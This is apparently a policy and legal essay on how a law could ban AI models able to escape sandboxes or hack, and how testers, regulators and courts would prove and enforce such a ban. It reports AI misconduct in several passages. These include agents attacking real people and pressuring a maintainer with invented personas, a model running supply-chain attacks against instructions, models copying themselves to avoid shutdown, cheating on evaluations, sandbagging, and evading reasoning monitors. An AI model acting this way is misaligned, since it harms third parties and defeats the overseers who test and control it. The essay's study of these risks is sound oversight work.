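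Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, but elsewhere they give its score as 49%. The 56% could be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56%, and the 49% could be the share of attempts that succeeded. The newer models could also use 40 times as many tokens. The trend is probably real, but a defendant's expert would ask about the two figures and the difference in tokens.

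GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped trying before its tokens ran out. The researchers suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but they cannot confirm this. Because it so often quit early, its score may reflect willingness as well as ability, and a ban that treated it as the safer model might underestimate what it can do.

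The test covers only known weaknesses, and nobody monitors the agent during it. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw, so a model could fail all 18 tasks and still be able to get out of a real sandbox. A model that solved every task might also be unable to escape a well-maintained sandbox. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute keeps a private set of tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train models for the test.

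### Attacking a simulated company

A ban on the ability to gain unauthorised access would instead need a test of whether a model can break into computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI tells the model to attack, so this test also measures capability.

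In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial systems which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. Because the number of successes on The Last Ones doubled in about a month under the same model name, a court order would have to identify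 the exact version.

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the earlier network, had no planted route for an attacker. The agents had to take administrator control of the part of the network where a fictional company did its research. They started with a connection but no login, and AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

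GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

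A configuration mistake had put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. The simulation had no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off an important Windows protection that did not work well there. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks the models are probably more capable than the test showed. Both views could be right, because skilled models may still struggle against a network that people are watching.

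Irregular, the testing company involved in several of the 2026 incidents, also uses real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty and would make a poor legal threshold.

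A prosecutor might prefer to use the developer's own statements as evidence. OpenAI concluded from its investigation that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Under a ban, that statement would amount to admitting an offense, and the company's lawyers would probably stop it from publishing similar findings in the future.

### Copying itself to another machine

A model that can copy itself is harder to shut down after it escapes. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for this capability. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, stealing a model's parameters, starting a copy on a new machine and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. The researchers saw no credible threat of self-replication yet, because models struggled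 to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, but much stronger models have since appeared.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reached a more alarming conclusion by testing the whole process at once. They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves, without explaining how, and gave each ten trials. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate copy running and responding to messages. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. A system with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in one of its ten trials, and a system with 123 billion succeeded in seven.

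OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues think the results differed largely because of the scaffold. Pan's team made its agents plan three steps ahead and state what they still lacked. The companies had not described their scaffolds in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The scaffold is a plausible explanation because the models that succeeded ranked well below OpenAI's and Google's on public leaderboards.

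But the tasks also differed, because Pan's systems copied themselves to a device they were allowed to use and had access to their parameters as ordinary files. A closed model such as OpenAI's would first have to steal its parameters from its developer. The study therefore shows that many models can install and start a copy of themselves, which is part of escaping, but not that they can break into the machine where the copy would run.

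The main experiment measures capability. The researchers also report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task detected that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These cases are evidence of propensity, though the researchers had arranged the situation.

### What models do without being told

In July 2026 a capability test unexpectedly produced evidence of propensity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept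 it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. AISI wrote in its technical report, excerpted by Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

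AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, since the internet connection was open on purpose. The runs are therefore poor evidence about whether the agents could break out of a sandbox.

By September, AISI was testing for this behaviour inside a complete simulation. Nobody asked the models to attack anything outside the stated task, so the test measured propensity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems.

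Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval and attacked, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A lawyer could call the reply ambiguous, though the tester could not have authorised an attack on a third party anyway. OpenAI's usual cyber filters were off, so the figures do not measure how often the public version would attack.

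Models also break the rules of ordinary tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching for the answer online or attacking a system that was not the target. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not cheat more often.

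Cheating usually inflates test scores, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results. For a break-out ban, though, the cheating may be the evidence. During one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The model earned no points, even though it had tried to do what a ban is meant to prevent.

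### What the numbers can prove

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If the law banned models that succeed at least half the time, this result would not show whether the ban covered Mythos Preview.

A lower threshold would help the prosecution, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the limit is 10%. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would still succeed three or more times in ten attempts surprisingly often:

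$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k} \approx 7\%$$

The calculation shows how often a model at the limit would do this well. It doesn't show that this model is 93% likely to be over the limit, because that chance also depends on what one believed before the test. Someone who initially treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance at about 98%. Opposing experts could present 93% and 98% to a jury, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

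Stronger results leave little doubt about whether a model exceeds the 10% limit. A model exactly at that limit would match the newer Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts only about once in 6,800 such tests. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, which leaves no reasonable doubt that it exceeds 10% there, at least from the starting position it had.

Proving that a model lacks the ability takes far more work. If a model never succeeds in n independent runs, the highest true rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

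$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Marchand and colleagues allowed five attempts at each task. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, and one that fails 30 out of 30 could still have a rate of about 9.5%. The table shows how many runs without a success a tester would need.

| True success rate to rule out | Runs needed at 95% confidence | Runs needed at 99% confidence |
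|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 44 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 runs about $500,000. A large developer could easily afford either, but the result would apply only to that network and that budget per run. Building enough realistic networks would probably be harder than paying for the runs, since Zero Energy alone took five months to build.

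Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not. Neither standard translates into a statistical confidence level. In a criminal case, the prosecution would have to prove that the model has the capability, and a dozen successes might be enough. If a regulator required developers to prove before release that their models lack the capability, the developers would need hundreds of runs without a success in each setting. If the law lets regulators act on a reasonable suspicion of danger, three successes in ten runs would be more than enough.

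Before they begin, testers should set a rule for when to stop. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but if a tester in a legal case could choose when to stop after seeing the results, the other side would suspect the tester of waiting for a convenient answer.

All these calculations assume that the model is trying. A model that fails on purpose could produce 299 clean runs as easily as one.

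### Sandbagging and test awareness

A model might sandbag because its developer trained it to fail a known test, or because it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. A capability ban would strengthen both incentives, since failing the test would keep the model legal.

In a 2025 "auditing game", AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to find them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from the others. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the hidden performance. But this training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a sudden gain did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

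That weakness matters less for a capability ban, because the ban would depend on what the model can do, not whether it was dishonest. It is harder to decide how much training testers may give the model. With too much, they might teach it to hack and then blame the developer for the result. A law could limit testers to a small, fixed amount of training, on the reasoning that a user could easily do the same.

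Models may also behave differently because they realise they are in a test. In a 2026 experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Test awareness could push a result in either direction. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its victims are fictional may attack more freely. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September results, and nobody knows whether Astra's 29.2% overestimates or underestimates what it would do in the real world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests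 of the model's behaviour does not establish reliability across settings.

Asking the model does not help much. In AISI's study of cheating, models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, although mainly when researchers had told them to. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's simulation unless the two sets of tests cover quite different situations.

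AISI proposes building tests from past incidents, since these show what models have done, but admits that such tests will not reveal new kinds of failure. Another remedy is to keep tests secret, as AISI does with its private set of sandbox tasks. But a defendant facing prison would have a strong claim to examine the test and have their own expert repeat it. A judge could restrict access to a few lawyers and experts, though some of those experts would probably work for AI developers. Once many of them had seen a test, it would have to be replaced.

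### Letting testers keep a forbidden model

Testers have to possess a model to test it. If a law banned every AI capable of breaking out, with no exceptions, AISI would break the law as soon as its test showed that a model had the capability. The law could protect developers by making them liable only after a prescribed test, but testers would still need permission to keep the model.

ControlAI's draft British bill would generally let testers keep such a model, but its ban on improving hacking skill makes no exception for government researchers. An AISI researcher who gave extra training to a model suspected of sandbagging could therefore risk prosecution. The researcher could argue that the training only revealed an ability the model already had, but in the auditing game it was hard to distinguish revealing a skill from improving it.

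An exemption for testers would need conditions, as AISI's July incident shows. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had not designed its monitoring to watch the test as it ran. It has since promised tighter control of internet access and live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. In October it described the security changes it had made and said more work remained.

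A regulator could license named testers and require them to use approved environments, keep full records and delete the model afterwards. British drug law is broadly similar in letting licensed laboratories hold drugs that are illegal for most people. A model is riskier to hold in one respect, because a thief can copy it without removing the original, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. Closing the internet connection would reduce the danger but make the test somewhat less realistic. That may be acceptable, since Zero Energy produced its striking results with the internet off.

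If the model were deleted, the defence in a criminal trial could not repeat the test. Someone would have to preserve the model, its scaffold and the simulated network until the last appeal, which could be years later. A court could let the testers keep a sealed copy for this purpose, but the state would then be storing a system it had prosecuted someone for creating.

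## Enforcing a ban within one country

A government can order a company on its territory to stop a training run, hand over a model or delete it. Those orders work best before anyone outside the company has a copy, which is also when outsiders know least about the model.

### Before the training run

Before training begins there is no model to test, so an enforcer can only judge the developer's plan. The enforcer can detect preparations for training a frontier model fairly easily, because it requires a very large number of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can train a hacking agent or a weather forecasting model, so the enforcer would need the developer's documents to find out which is planned, including the training tasks and the behaviour that training will reward.

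A licence would require the developer to hand these over and wait for permission. The regulator could refuse, limit the size of the run, or insist that the developer leave out hacking exercises. Signs that someone was preparing a large unlicensed run would be enough to trigger an inspection.

For decades, American officials have certified each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Flying is very safe, but the system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down by itself, and later widened the conditions in which it did so. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had hidden the change from the officials deciding what training airline pilots needed. An AI regulator would depend at least as heavily on what the developer told it, and training plans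 change more often than airliner designs do.

Companies that rent out computing power could give the regulator a second source of information, as ControlAI's draft bill proposes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly directed the US Commerce Department to require reports from developers on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

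Banks already report on their customers in this way. In the United States they must report cash transactions above $10,000 and anything that looks like money laundering. Criminals split deposits to stay under the limit, so Congress made that a crime. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several suppliers, although sending data between distant sites would slow the training. Some banks also neglect the duty. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after leaving about $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years. Some large AI developers own data centres and so have no supplier to report them, which means the duty would have to fall on whoever controls the chips.

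### During training

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and an inspector could test these for hacking skill. A sharp rise in skill between two checkpoints, or use of computing power that nobody at the company could explain, would justify a closer look. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect AI agents that start training runs without authorisation. A company cannot report a run it does not know about, so an inspector would need access to the same tools.

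The most useful order at this stage is often a pause. The developer can resume from the last checkpoint, so a mistaken pause wastes time but does not destroy the model. A regulator can therefore order a pause on weaker evidence than it would need to order the model deleted.

Monitoring computing power becomes less useful after the main training run, because developers then train the model further on particular tasks, which can add hacking skill with much less computation. An enforcer who tracked only large runs would miss this, so someone has to examine the training tasks.

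### The internal-deployment gap

Developers usually use a new model internally before customers can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would start out inside the companies that built them, and warned that this stage appeared to be ungoverned.

A check made only before public release misses internal use, because a company may release a model late or not at all. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was also in internal use. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham uses the Hugging Face case to argue that clearing each model before release cannot be enough, since the most capable and least restricted versions exist inside the companies first.

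Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs. Internal use also lacks the usual outside warnings, because no customers are there to complain and independent researchers and competitors have nothing to examine.

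Kwon and Casper found gaps in all four sets of rules they studied, from the European Union, California, New York and the US Congress. The clearest is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Developers would have to give the government code, training data and model parameters on request. But officials cannot send a request to a company unless they know the bill covers it, and the bill's ban on deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable internal model for years without officials finding out, unless an employee told them. New York's law requires developers to register, but not to disclose which systems they are running.

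An internal model can also change a great deal after testing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though no single change seemed worth reporting. Under most of the rules they studied, the company decides which changes matter.

A break-out ban could instead list the changes that require a new test, such as internet access, training on hacking tasks, or a tenfold increase in the number of agents running together. These triggers are crude, and some would force pointless tests. But an inspector could check them against company records without arguing about whether a change was "material".

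The frequency of inspections matters too. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license independent auditors, who would normally audit developers twice a year. Dillingham calls this insufficient and wants continuous monitoring. OpenAI's chronology supports him. Its agents first reached the internet on May 26 and got out by a new route 43 days later, on July 8. An audit on a random day in a six-month cycle would have had about a one in four chance of falling between those dates, and the auditor might still have missed the signs.

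Clymer and colleagues propose continuous tests of models in internal use, interviews with technical staff, and new legal powers to intervene quickly. When they wrote in April 2025, the British and American government institutes had no mechanism for assessing such models and saw them only before external release.

### Inspectors on site

The nuclear industry offers the best precedent for continuous oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at power plants, and Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. On June 27, on-call staff at OpenAI decided that an alert did not require them to stop the test. A resident inspector could have seen the same alert and, with the right powers, stopped the test.

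But inspectors can be on site and still miss a serious danger. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Workers found the hole in March 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted plants of this kind to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but had let Davis-Besse run into February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed this largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

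An AI inspector would face similar pressure, since an idle cluster of chips is very expensive and the developer would blame the inspector for every false alarm. The law could reduce that pressure by requiring a run to stop automatically after certain events, such as an agent's first unauthorised connection to the internet. The inspector would then decide only when the run could restart, and would not have to defend stopping it. Hiring inspectors would still be difficult, because many qualified people would have worked for a developer or might hope to.

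### Whistleblowers and records

Employees may know things that an inspector would not think to ask about, such as why a team added a set of hacking tasks. Financial regulation shows how to encourage them to speak and how a badly drafted protection can fail. A 2010 law lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pay people whose information leads to large penalties, and it lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that only people who have reported to the SEC can sue under that provision. Paul Somers had lost his job after telling senior managers about his concerns, but the provision did not protect him because he had not gone to the SEC.

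Most engineers who see something odd in an AI agent's logs will tell a colleague or manager first, so a ban should protect internal reports as well as reports to the regulator. It should also protect everyone who works on the model, including contractors. California's narrower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. As Kwon and Casper observe, even good protection is limited because insiders still have to recognise a problem and accept some risk to their careers.

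Records let an enforcer reconstruct what happened without relying on anyone's memory. Airliners carry flight recorders for this reason, and investigators have used them to make flying safer. But the recorders are useful only if they keep the right data for long enough. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so the recording of the accident was lost. Boeing also could not find paperwork for the panel's earlier removal at the factory.

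AI developers would need to keep logs for months, because OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion long after it happened. They would also need to store the logs where the agents could not alter them, because Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in some transcripts. A copy sent straight to a separate organisation would be safer than one on the developer's own network, though it would contain many commercial secrets and become a target for thieves.

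### Making companies and managers pay

Strict liability would make developers pay for every intrusion by their agents, whether or not they were careless. That would give them a reason to find the weaknesses themselves, and it works without an inspector noticing anything in advance. It also avoids having to prove what someone intended.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 shows how differently the law can treat companies and people. An explosion on the oil rig killed 11 workers. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. Prosecutors also charged two supervisors with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison. It is hard to prove that any one person committed the crime when many people each make a small part of a bad decision.

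Under American food law, executives can be convicted of violations they did not intend. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and had failed to do so. He was fined $250. A similar rule for AI could make a named executive legally responsible for each frontier model. Because the rule would punish people for failures they may not have known about, it is easier to defend with modest penalties than with the decades-long prison sentences in some proposed bans.

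Damages also have limits as a deterrent. A developer cannot pay more than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little once the possible harm is great enough to bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would help, and Dillingham mentions premiums based on risk audits, as in the nuclear industry. Neither damages nor insurance will reassure supporters of a ban who fear human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive compensation.

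### Can a developer remove the capability?

When a test finds that a model has the forbidden capability, the regulator has to choose between ordering the developer to delete the model and letting the developer try to remove the capability. Deletion has a precedent. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete the models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. The developer of a frontier model that was very expensive to train will argue hard for a chance to fix it.

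The quickest repair is unlearning, training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge. The evidence that this works is poor. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model treated with RMU, a well-known method that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of its hazardous capabilities. RMU had left the knowledge in the model, as training a model to refuse does.

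*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness to models learning to suppress an answer while keeping the knowledge behind it. It proposes a method that prevents this and reports better resistance to retraining with almost no loss of general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another improvement, but it tests only retraining attacks and warns that developers may trust unlearning too much as a safety guarantee.

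Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two words from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

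That is impressive, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 to $200 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material, since the biology data they used came from a set of tests and texts that cost more than $200,000 to make. Such material is probably easier to find for hacking, because security researchers regularly publish detailed accounts of flaws and attacks.

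The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed. The tests measured knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions, whereas a hacking agent can often work out an attack by reading code and experimenting. Filtering out facts about past attacks may do little to prevent that.

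Filtering also depends on sorting an enormous collection of text correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a way to tolerate mistakes. They split a model's parameters into two groups:

$$\theta = \{\theta_{\text{forget}},\ \theta_{\text{retain}}\}$$

When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the "forget" parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, those parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Text whose label is uncertain can change any of the parameters, but dangerous knowledge in it still tends to collect in the "forget" parameters. After training, the developer sets the "forget" parameters to zero.

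The researchers used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. It took just as much text after strict filtering, but that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and the new method kept more of this knowledge. Training took about 6% more computation. The model had only 254 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, and biology is easier to separate from the rest of Wikipedia than hacking is from programming.

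The method would also conflict with a strict capability ban, because the developer has a complete model with the forbidden skill until it zeroes the "forget" parameters. The ban would make possessing that model illegal, even though the method is one of the more promising routes to a safe model.

### Anthropic's attempts to hold back hacking skill

Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skill in models it sells, and its experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 may have had some effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's test results as showing that the model is better than Opus 4.6 in general but about as good at hacking. If the effort had done nothing, hacking skill might have improved along with everything else.

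Anthropic tried the simpler policy of not training the next two models in the line on hacking tasks. It acknowledges in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 became much better at these tasks anyway as its general ability improved. In the company's tests, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, nearly matching Mythos 5's 80%, according to Quartz (2026). But Opus 5 turned the flaws into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

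Anthropic says Opus 5 comes close to its best public model in general ability, so weaker general ability probably does not explain all of the difference. A developer may be able to sell a model that is excellent at programming but much worse at attacks than it could have been. However, these figures are Anthropic's own, and they do not show whether a little training on attacks would close the gap.

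A regulator could accept the removal of the banned capability from a closed model, because the developer controls the parameters and can keep testing the model. For a model that anyone will be able to retrain, the regulator should first try to restore the capability by retraining it. The law could set a budget for this, such as a number of tokens, and count the capability as removed only if the model stayed below the ban's threshold afterwards.

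### Release and open-weight models

Once a model is released, the regulator can see how outsiders use it, and reports from users and researchers can trigger a new inspection. If the model is closed, the regulator can order the developer to improve its filters, limit access to approved customers or withdraw it. Publishing the parameters removes these options, so the check before release is the last one that can stop an open-weight model from spreading.

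Open-weight models might reach a forbidden level only months after the best closed models do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AISI in July 2026, puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. AISI had not tried to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI also warned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

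Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, had mixed results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But in a test of attacks on browser software, it did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

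A national ban could still make such a model harder to use after people have downloaded it. The government could order websites in the country to remove it, forbid cloud companies to run it, and bar businesses from building products on it. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users depend on a cloud company that would obey. The law could also punish people who retrain a model to attack, as ControlAI's draft would.

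No order can recall the copies of a banned model or establish how many exist. A hosting company could look for files identical to the banned ones, but it would miss any copy whose parameters had been changed slightly. In 2000 an American court barred a hacker magazine from publishing DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The program stayed easy to find, and some people printed its code on T-shirts.

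Authorities also could not identify users of downloaded models by unusual spending. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested. Reports on computing power can help authorities find someone training a frontier model, but they are almost useless for finding someone running a downloaded one.

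The objection that a national ban disarms local defenders is stronger when attackers can download foreign models only a few months behind the best. Supporters can reply that open-weight developers may be learning from the more advanced closed models, so stopping work on those models would slow open-weight developers too. How much it would slow them is unknown. If they can keep advancing alone, a ban in one country would delay attackers' access to these systems by only months.

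### Models already in use

A ban might immediately make several models already on sale illegal. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by August 2026. Kimi K3 had also completed it by then. The following month, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest hacking capabilities of any models it had released. GPT-6 Astra later beat AISI's harder network. A law that used any of these results as its threshold would apply to products that many businesses rely on.

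The United States has already shown that a government can quickly cut off access to such a model. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it restricted internal use, which a rule about public release would not have done.

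The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. The episode shows that withdrawing a closed model is technically easy. It provides less evidence about whether a government could keep one off the market for years while customers and investors asked for it back. Anthropic kept the models' parameters throughout, so it could restore the service almost at once. A ban on possession would also have to cover the parameters.

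Lawmakers could include a grace period to give customers time to move to an older model. Many customers may find this tolerable, since Anthropic's products already pass some blocked requests to an older model. The regulator could use the same months to test existing models and tell each developer whether its models would be banned. American and European law both forbid punishing people for an act that was legal when they did it, so prosecutors could not charge anyone for training a model before the ban, but they could charge a developer that kept running it afterwards.

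Exempting existing models would cause less disruption but would leave the most capable ones in use. It could also encourage developers to finish models early. When Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994, it let owners keep those they already had, and manufacturers raised production before the ban took effect. Lawmakers could discourage a similar rush by exempting only models that were in public use when the bill first appeared, and by ending the exemption for any model that its developer trained further. Developers would then have to retire exempt models eventually, because customers would expect updates that the law did not allow.

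## Export controls on intrusion software and AI models

Governments began controlling exports of hacking systems in 2013, and in June 2026 the United States used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models. The order is probably the closest any government has come to a capability ban, because it restricted the models for their hacking ability before any public reports of harm. But Anthropic could keep owning and training both models, since export law limits who may receive an item and doesn't prohibit making it.

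### A list, a licence and exemptions

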